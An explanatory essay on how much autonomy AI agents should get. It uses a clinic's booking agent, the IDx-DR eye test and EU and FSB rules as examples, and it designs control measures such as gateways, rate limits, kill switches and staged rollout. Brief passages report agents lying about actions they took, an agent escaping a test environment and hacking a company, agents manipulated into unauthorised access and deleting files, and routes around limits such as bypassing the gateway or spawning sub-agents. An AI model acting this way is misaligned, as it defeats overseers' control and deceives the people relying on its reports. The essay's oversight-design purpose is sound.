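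Including a wiped calendar in the expected cost doesn't help much, because its probability is too uncertain. If $n$ trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 5,000 actions without a failure, the expected cost of a wiped calendar could be anywhere from nothing to 600 minutes per action. The clinic should instead deny the agent permission to delete more than one booking at a time, which requires no estimate of the probability.

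Ordinary error rates can be uncertain too. If the agent makes 2 errors in 200 test actions, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Letting the agent act alone with an undo button is worthwhile as long as the rate is below 5%, because $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$, so the test supports that choice. Without the undo button, the rate would have to be below 0.75%, and 200 actions are far too few to establish that. The clinic would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

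Expected cost also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Suppose the agent offers each free slot to whoever answers a text first. This would save the staff time on every cancellation, but patients without mobile phones would wait longer. The total could be positive even though those patients gain nothing and never agreed to the arrangement. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that has access to a user's calls and social media and publishes intimate details about other people. An approval button doesn't protect those people, because the user presses it. The clinic could set a limit on the harm to any group of patients, whatever the average benefit.

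### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints that people have set. It is the highest of their five levels. Below it are a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, one that chooses between paths, one that chooses which tools to use and how, and one that also decides which steps to take and when to stop. Their argument has roughly these steps:

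1. Each level gives the system control that a person had before, and risks to people rise as a result.
2. The language models behind today's agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and these faults compound when an agent takes many steps.
3. At the four lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches that they didn't foresee, and may override its limits.
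4. Agents that remain partly under human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits, and full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, which they used to assess 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They reasoned about how each value would change from one level of autonomy to the next and didn't measure how often agents cause harm. For several values, including efficiency, they found that benefits rise along with risks. A riskier agent therefore doesn't necessarily do more harm than good, and their conclusion depends heavily on the claim that full autonomy offers no clear benefit.

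Programmers who use coding agents would probably dispute that claim. In the table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code counts as fully autonomous, which would include many ordinary coding agents. The definition in the text is narrower because it requires code that goes beyond set constraints. Under that definition, the ban would not cover an agent that runs its code only in an isolated test environment, as long as the isolation holds. This makes the argument much more convincing, since few uses seem to need an agent that nobody can restrict.

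Mitchell and colleagues also note that some people favour full autonomy because it could help us understand intelligence or counterbalance human error. Some expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control even over such a system.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example strongly supports an independent check before an irreversible act. It gives less support to human approval in general, because these people had a second source of information. If they had seen only the faulty display, they might have approved a response.

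Mitchell and colleagues want reliable overrides, clear boundaries and proof that agents stay within them. None of these requires a person to approve every step, so human control can still be useful when catch rates are low. For example, a clinic can prevent its agent from deleting the calendar without asking anyone to watch for the attempt.

The argument also permits a good deal of autonomy. An agent that cancels patients' appointments without asking anyone, using tools its developers supplied, is at the paper's fourth level and so isn't fully autonomous. The ban doesn't cover it, so the clinic needs other criteria to decide whether to allow it.

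### When people are slower or less accurate

The case for autonomy starts with comparing the machine to the people who would otherwise decide. If people are less accurate or too slow, and their review doesn't improve the machine's decisions, requiring a person makes things worse for those affected. In emergency braking, for example, a person can't respond in time. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, when AI was more accurate than people alone, adding a person usually lowered its performance.

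Access can matter more than accuracy. Diabetes can damage the retina. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but many patients are never examined. *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, from the American Medical Association, quotes Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist who founded a company that sells automated eye tests. He cites studies in which between 15% and 50% of the patients who need an examination get one, and puts the price at $220 with a specialist and $30 to $50 with his system.

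Suppose 40% of patients see a specialist who detects 73% of disease, while 90% would take an automated test that detects 87%. The specialists would find 29% of all disease and the test would find 78%. Even a test that detected half of the disease in the people who took it would find 45% of all disease. An automated system can therefore help more patients than specialists do, even if it is worse at detecting disease.

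A machine that outperforms a person may still do worse than the two judging each case independently. If the test misses 13% of patients with disease, the specialist misses 27%, and their misses are independent, referring everyone whom either flags would miss 3.5%. This would produce more false alarms and require a specialist for every patient, when the test was meant to relieve a shortage of specialists. But where specialists are available, comparing the machine with one person leaves out an option that may be better than either.

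The comparison can also shift over time because people who rely on a machine get less practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite students who gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, then did significantly worse once the prompts were removed. A clinic might take its nurses' declining accuracy as a reason to give the classifier more autonomy, even though the classifier caused part of the decline. Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing a skill isn't always a problem, such as when a programmer works better with AI help than they ever did alone. The loss matters more if the clinic expects nurses to take over when the system fails.

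### Decisions that need an accountable person

Some people would object to leaving certain decisions to a machine even if it were more accurate than any person. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* raises the question of whether it is morally acceptable to delegate the care of someone's health completely to a machine. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Some decisions can seriously harm a person or deny them something they have a claim to.
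2. That person has a right to reasons, a hearing if they object, and redress if the decision was wrong.
3. An AI system can produce text that looks like reasons, but it can't take the blame or make amends.
4. Only someone who made the decision, or could have stopped it, can properly answer for it.
5. A person should therefore make such decisions, whatever the machine's accuracy.

The clearest objection to insisting on a human decision is that it can lead to more errors. If a machine misses 13% of cases and a doctor misses 27%, insisting on the doctor means 140 more missed cases among every 1,000 patients with the disease. Most of those patients would surely prefer an early diagnosis to a person who can explain a late one. I find no convincing reply to this objection for tasks like detecting disease, where there is a correct answer.

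The argument is stronger where a decision weighs one interest against another, such as whether to remove an abusive patient from the clinic's list. People disagree about the right answer, so nobody can measure a machine's accuracy without relying on someone's judgement, and the patient's claim to a hearing counts for more.

An organisation, rather than an individual, might answer for a machine's decisions. The manufacturer or the clinic can pay compensation, and a medical director can explain why the clinic chose a threshold. That is probably enough when cases are similar. It works less well for a patient whose circumstances the clinic didn't anticipate, who needs someone with the power to change the decision. The clinic could let the system decide and let patients appeal to a person, provided they learn of the decision before it harms them.

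Naming an accountable person can also be unfair to that person. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. AJMC (2026) reports that US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. But a receptionist who has half a minute per request and catches 13.6% of errors can't prevent most of the harm, so holding her accountable for it gives patients someone to blame but doesn't make them safer.

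Liability can weaken human review. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) explains that a doctor might be liable for ignoring a correct recommendation for standard care or for following a wrong recommendation for nonstandard care. Simulated jurors often excused the doctor who followed the system. If real courts do the same, the law will add to the pressure on reviewers to agree with the system.

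### An autonomous eye test

In April 2018, IDx-DR, the test that Abràmoff's company developed, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each retina. The software then gives either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. Approval by the clinic's own doctor would add little, since many primary care doctors don't feel able to judge a retina.

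IDx-DR's operating limits are narrow. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts it to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It detects only retinopathy that is more than mild, and the label warns that it doesn't screen for glaucoma. If it gives no result, staff must retest the patient immediately or refer them to a specialist.

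*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects an eye disease from photographs on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. For comparison, an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with results from both, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After correction for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Sensitivity was above the goal of 85%, but its 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below that goal.

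The rule for unusable images affects how many people with the disease the test catches. The software gave no result for 33 people whom the centre could grade, and 10 of them had the disease. If clinics treated "no result" as negative, the test would catch 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. If they referred all 33, it would catch 183, or 88%, but 23 of the referrals would be unnecessary.

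The severity of the missed cases and the time available to find them also favour autonomy here. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight, so most of the 25 people it missed had less advanced disease. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly and that later tests would provide further chances to find it. But those chances aren't independent, because the software usually gives the same person the same result. In a separate study, operators repeated the whole test ten times on each of 24 people, and 23 got the same result every time. That consistency is desirable, but it means an immediate repeat would probably reproduce a mistake. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible.

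The maker also accepts liability. Abràmoff argues, in an article by the AMA, that primary care doctors leave the diagnosis to the software, so its creator should be responsible for its performance. He adds that this is now AMA policy. According to DAIC, his company bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Liability gives the company a financial reason to prevent errors, though Saenz and colleagues, including Abràmoff, note that makers may negotiate contracts that limit what they owe.

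Evidence since the trial is mixed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the same software, tested on the same photographs, had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. A clinic that quotes an error rate therefore also has to say what it counts as an error.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital without using drops to widen their pupils or retaking photographs that the software rejected. Only 63.4% got a result. The original trial allowed retakes and used drops when necessary, and 64.7% of its participants succeeded at the first attempt. Much of the difference in usable results between the two studies may therefore come from the procedure rather than the software.

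Among the German patients who had both a software result and a specialist's examination, the software rated the disease as more severe than the specialist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. Ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs also gave lower ratings than the software in 43.6% of cases. These errors mostly lead to needless referrals rather than missed disease. But the study included children, people with treated retinopathy and a second type of camera, all outside the US limits, so it provides little evidence of the software's accuracy within those limits.

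The best evidence of benefit concerns access. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an immediate automated test or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone assigned to the automated test completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Abràmoff is a co-author, and the participants were younger than the US authorisation allows.

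Of the 25 people the software flagged, 16 saw a specialist. In the other group, 18 people saw one, and none of those 18 had the disease. The software therefore directed specialist visits to people more likely to need them, without increasing the number of visits. Judged against a specialist's review of the photographs, the software's specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 people were flagged wrongly.

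Specialists will correct those false alarms. To estimate the missed cases, a clinic could have specialists examine a random 5% of the people the software clears, the same check as for messages labelled routine. If the software clears 1,000 people a year, specialists would examine 50 of them and find about two missed cases at the trial's rate. Two cases are too few to show whether performance has changed, so the maker would have to pool results from the clinics that use the test, which it reports number more than 1,000.

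## How limits are required, enforced and revised

The US regulator wrote IDx-DR's operating limits into its authorisation, down to the model of camera. Regulators don't set specific limits for most AI systems before they go into use. Instead, laws and official guidance describe in general terms what control people should keep, and each organisation has to turn that into limits its system can't exceed.

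### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For health data, a contract is not enough, so a clinic would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

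The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the score hadn't counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated it.

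The judgment matters for the clinic's classifier because, although the classifier officially only advises, the clinic draws strongly on the label "routine" when it leaves a message in the queue. Whether the label falls under Article 22 then depends on how significantly the delay affects the patient. An hour's delay in answering a prescription query probably isn't significant, but a day's delay in answering a message about chest pain surely is. No court has settled this question for a system like the clinic's.

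### Information, oversight and accuracy under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may fail. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system performs for particular groups, such as the clinic's patients who write in a second language.

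Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs become later training data, as could happen if the clinic retrained its classifier only on nurses' corrections.

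These three articles do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 13 to 15, for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
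| AI Act Articles 13 to 15, for AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which may or may not cover a clinic's inbox. If the classifier counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, the later date could apply. The agent that cancels appointments acts with less supervision than the classifier, but it is probably not high-risk, so the Act might never limit it.

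### Approval triggers for banks

Financial regulators have dealt with agents more directly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. The final version contains 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

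The draft already recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size (CNA, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). The final version recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and describes more intensive oversight as critical for higher-risk uses (CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

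A trigger is useful only if a program can check it. "Ask when unsure" leaves the choice to the agent, and language models often fail to recognise when they should ask. The clinic could instead require approval whenever its records show that the patient has more than one booking that day, the appointment is an operation, or the request comes from someone else's account.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", which would have meant adapting controls from human resources. The final text instead warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase had argued for focusing on the controls a firm needs instead of on similarities to employees.

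Dropping the comparison makes sense because an agent's record is a weaker guide to its future behavior than a person's. A receptionist who has cancelled appointments correctly for a year probably won't start cancelling operations tomorrow, and she knows she could lose her job if she did. But an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A clinic that gives its agent access to the billing system would therefore need to test it again as if it were new.

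### Green's objection to required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty systems. Governments and suppliers can point to a human check that doesn't work, and then blame the person who was supposed to perform it.

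The experiments on human review support the first step, especially the experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands. Whether the second step applies depends on what each rule accepts as oversight.

Article 22 is vulnerable to token human review because it applies only when no human makes the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to fix this with guidelines, revised in 2018, under which a token gesture doesn't count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But token review is hard to tell from real review in the records. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a nurse who reviews its labels perfectly will agree with 90% of them, and so will a nurse who overrules one in ten at random.

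Article 14 goes further by addressing automation bias and requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Article 15 requires developers to declare the accuracy of the system alone, not of the system and its reviewer together. Even if a developer supplies clear instructions, a working stop button and a warning about automation bias, reviewers might still miss most errors. A regulator could close this gap by treating measured catch rates as evidence of whether oversight is effective.

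The FSB's triggers avoid part of the problem by concentrating approvals on the riskiest actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale had already shaped the June draft. Still, the 12 practices DIGIT lists include regular tests of AI systems but not of the people who approve the systems' actions.

Green's objection is weaker against the right to contest a decision. A reviewer who reads hundreds of cases does not know which are wrong, whereas a patient who complains identifies one case and often supplies the missing fact. The right to contest can therefore work even where routine approval fails, though a patient whose message sits in the routine queue may not know that software put it there.

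Green wants institutions that plan to adopt an algorithm to first show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. For a clinic, most of the effort would go into testing the nurses with planted errors, which seems reasonable if the clinic is going to rely on them as a safeguard.

### Limits outside the model

Even a well-chosen limit has to be enforced, because instructions alone do not constrain an AI system. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that CNA lists among policymakers' concerns.

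The clinic can put a separate program, often called a gateway, between the agent and the calendar. A cancellation then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends a request that names the patient, the booking and the message it is responding to.
2. The gateway checks the request against the clinic's limits.
3. If the request is within the limits, the gateway changes the calendar, using a password that the agent never sees. Otherwise it sends the request to a receptionist.
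4. The gateway records the request and the result.

Even if the agent misreads the message or ignores its instructions, it can't cancel an operation if the gateway blocks the request. This protection fails if the agent can bypass the gateway, for example with a general tool for editing the clinic's database.

Permissions should be as narrow as the task. An agent that may cancel only one booking, belonging to the patient who wrote, can do less damage in a single mistake than one that may cancel any appointment in the calendar. JPMorgan Chase recommends giving agents their own identifiers, which would let the clinic withdraw one agent's permissions without affecting the others. Ramasamy, an individual respondent to the FSB's draft, proposed that an agent's limits should also apply to any agent it creates. Otherwise the clinic's agent could create another agent to carry out a task that it is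 forbidden to do itself.

Ramasamy also warned that several low-risk steps can add up to a high-risk action, so a limit on each action isn't enough. If the agent may refund up to £20 without approval, a hundred refunds could cost £2,000, so the clinic also needs a daily limit on the total refunded. It needs to limit the number of actions too. Suppose patients normally cancel about 40 appointments a day, and the gateway allows 10 cancellations an hour. If a faulty update makes the agent cancel every appointment it can find, and staff notice within two hours, about 20 patients are affected instead of thousands. The gateway has to count across all copies of the agent, since five copies with separate counters could cancel 50 appointments an hour. On a snowy day, when many patients cancel, the cap will also hold up genuine cancellations, which staff then have to handle.

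An undo period gives people time to correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. The gateway could text the patient immediately but wait before releasing the slot. Suppose a wrong cancellation wastes 10 minutes if the patient reacts in time and 200 if not. If 60% of patients react within an hour and 90% within four hours, the average loss is 86 minutes with a one-hour wait and 29 with a four-hour wait. If 1% of cancellations are wrong, the longer wait saves about 0.6 minutes per cancellation. If an unfilled slot wastes 20 minutes, the longer wait is worthwhile if it leaves fewer than about 3 extra slots in 100 unfilled. For an appointment this afternoon there is no time to wait, so a receptionist should approve the cancellation first.

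The gateway should write the log, because agents' own accounts are unreliable. Some of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested carried out an action and then claimed they hadn't. JPMorgan Chase suggests that, depending on the use, records may show who invoked, approved, configured or supervised an agent. The clinic should also record which versions of the model and the limits were in use, so that it can find every cancellation made under a faulty version. The agent must not be able to edit these records.

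Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent even if it ignores a message telling it to stop. A switch that makes the gateway refuse all further requests does this, provided the agent has no access to the switch or the gateway's settings. Any receptionist should be able to use the switch. The clinic also has to decide what happens to half-finished tasks. If staff stop the agent after it has reserved a patient's new slot but before it has released the old one, the patient is left with two bookings, which is much better than none.

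The clinic should test these limits by trying to make the agent break them. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's report in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A blocked attempt shows that the gateway works, but also that the agent would do harm without it.

### Widening the limits in stages

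The clinic can start with an agent that isn't allowed to change anything, then widen the limits as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Records what it would have done, while staff work as usual | Few errors across enough separate cases |
| Advice | Suggests a booking, and a receptionist makes the change | Staff do at least as well with its suggestions as without them |
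| Approval | Prepares the change and waits for a yes | A low error rate in an independent check, and successful tests of the gateway and the undo period |
| Action within limits | Cancels alone in a few listed situations | Continued random checks before the clinic adds any situation to the list |

In the silent trial, receptionists handle every request without seeing the agent's choice, and someone then investigates each disagreement. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

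$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With one error, it could be as high as about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 cases without an error, which would take 75 days at 40 cancellations a day.

On the earlier figures, an agent with an undo button is worth having if its error rate is below 5%, and 300 error-free cases are more than enough to show that it is. Without an undo button, the error rate has to be below 0.75%, which takes about 400 error-free cases to show.

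The cases also have to be independent, and enough of them have to be urgent. If the 300 requests were 30 situations that each came up ten times with the same result, the clinic would have only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 9.5%. A trial of the classifier on 300 messages would include only about 15 urgent ones. Even if the classifier caught all 15, the upper limit on the share of urgent messages it misses would be 18%.

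The advice stage is meant to show how staff will react to the agent, which the silent trial can't do. The clinic can compare receptionists' accuracy with and without suggestions, and include some deliberately wrong suggestions. If accuracy falls with suggestions, the clinic should improve how they are displayed or drop them before going further.

The approval stage can easily give false reassurance. Suppose receptionists approve 300 cancellations and find nothing wrong. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, the agent's true error rate could be as high as $0.0099/0.136 \approx 7\%$. The clinic therefore can't rely on how rarely staff reject a cancellation, and has to check a random sample of approved cancellations independently, for instance by calling the patients.

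At first, the list of situations in which the agent acts alone should be short. It might include only requests that name the appointment, come from patients with a single booking, and are made at least two days ahead. Success with these requests would not show that the agent can handle patients with two bookings, so the clinic would have to take that situation through the approval stage separately.

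### When to go back

The clinic should decide in advance what will narrow the limits again, because staff who depend on the agent will find reasons to keep it running. Some actions by the agent, such as cancelling an operation or trying to get around the gateway, should return it to the approval stage immediately. A new model, tool or set of instructions should send it back to the silent trial. Staff can rerun old cases quickly, but they should add new ones in case the developer has tuned the agent to the old ones.

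Ordinary errors need a numerical trigger. Suppose the agent handles 200 cancellations a week with an error rate of 0.5%, so the clinic expects one error a week. If the agent needs human approval again after four errors in a week, chance alone will set off this trigger about once a year. If the error rate rises to 3%, there is about an 85% chance that the trigger will be set off in the first week. A trigger of two errors would react faster, but chance alone would set it off about one week in four. These figures assume that every error is detected, so the clinic would need a lower trigger if patients report only some of them.

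Developers can apply the same principle before releasing a model. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report covered by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A high score for completing tasks wouldn't reveal this problem. A clinic can include the same kind of test in its silent trial by counting every request that the gateway would have refused, even when the agent would have cancelled the right appointment.
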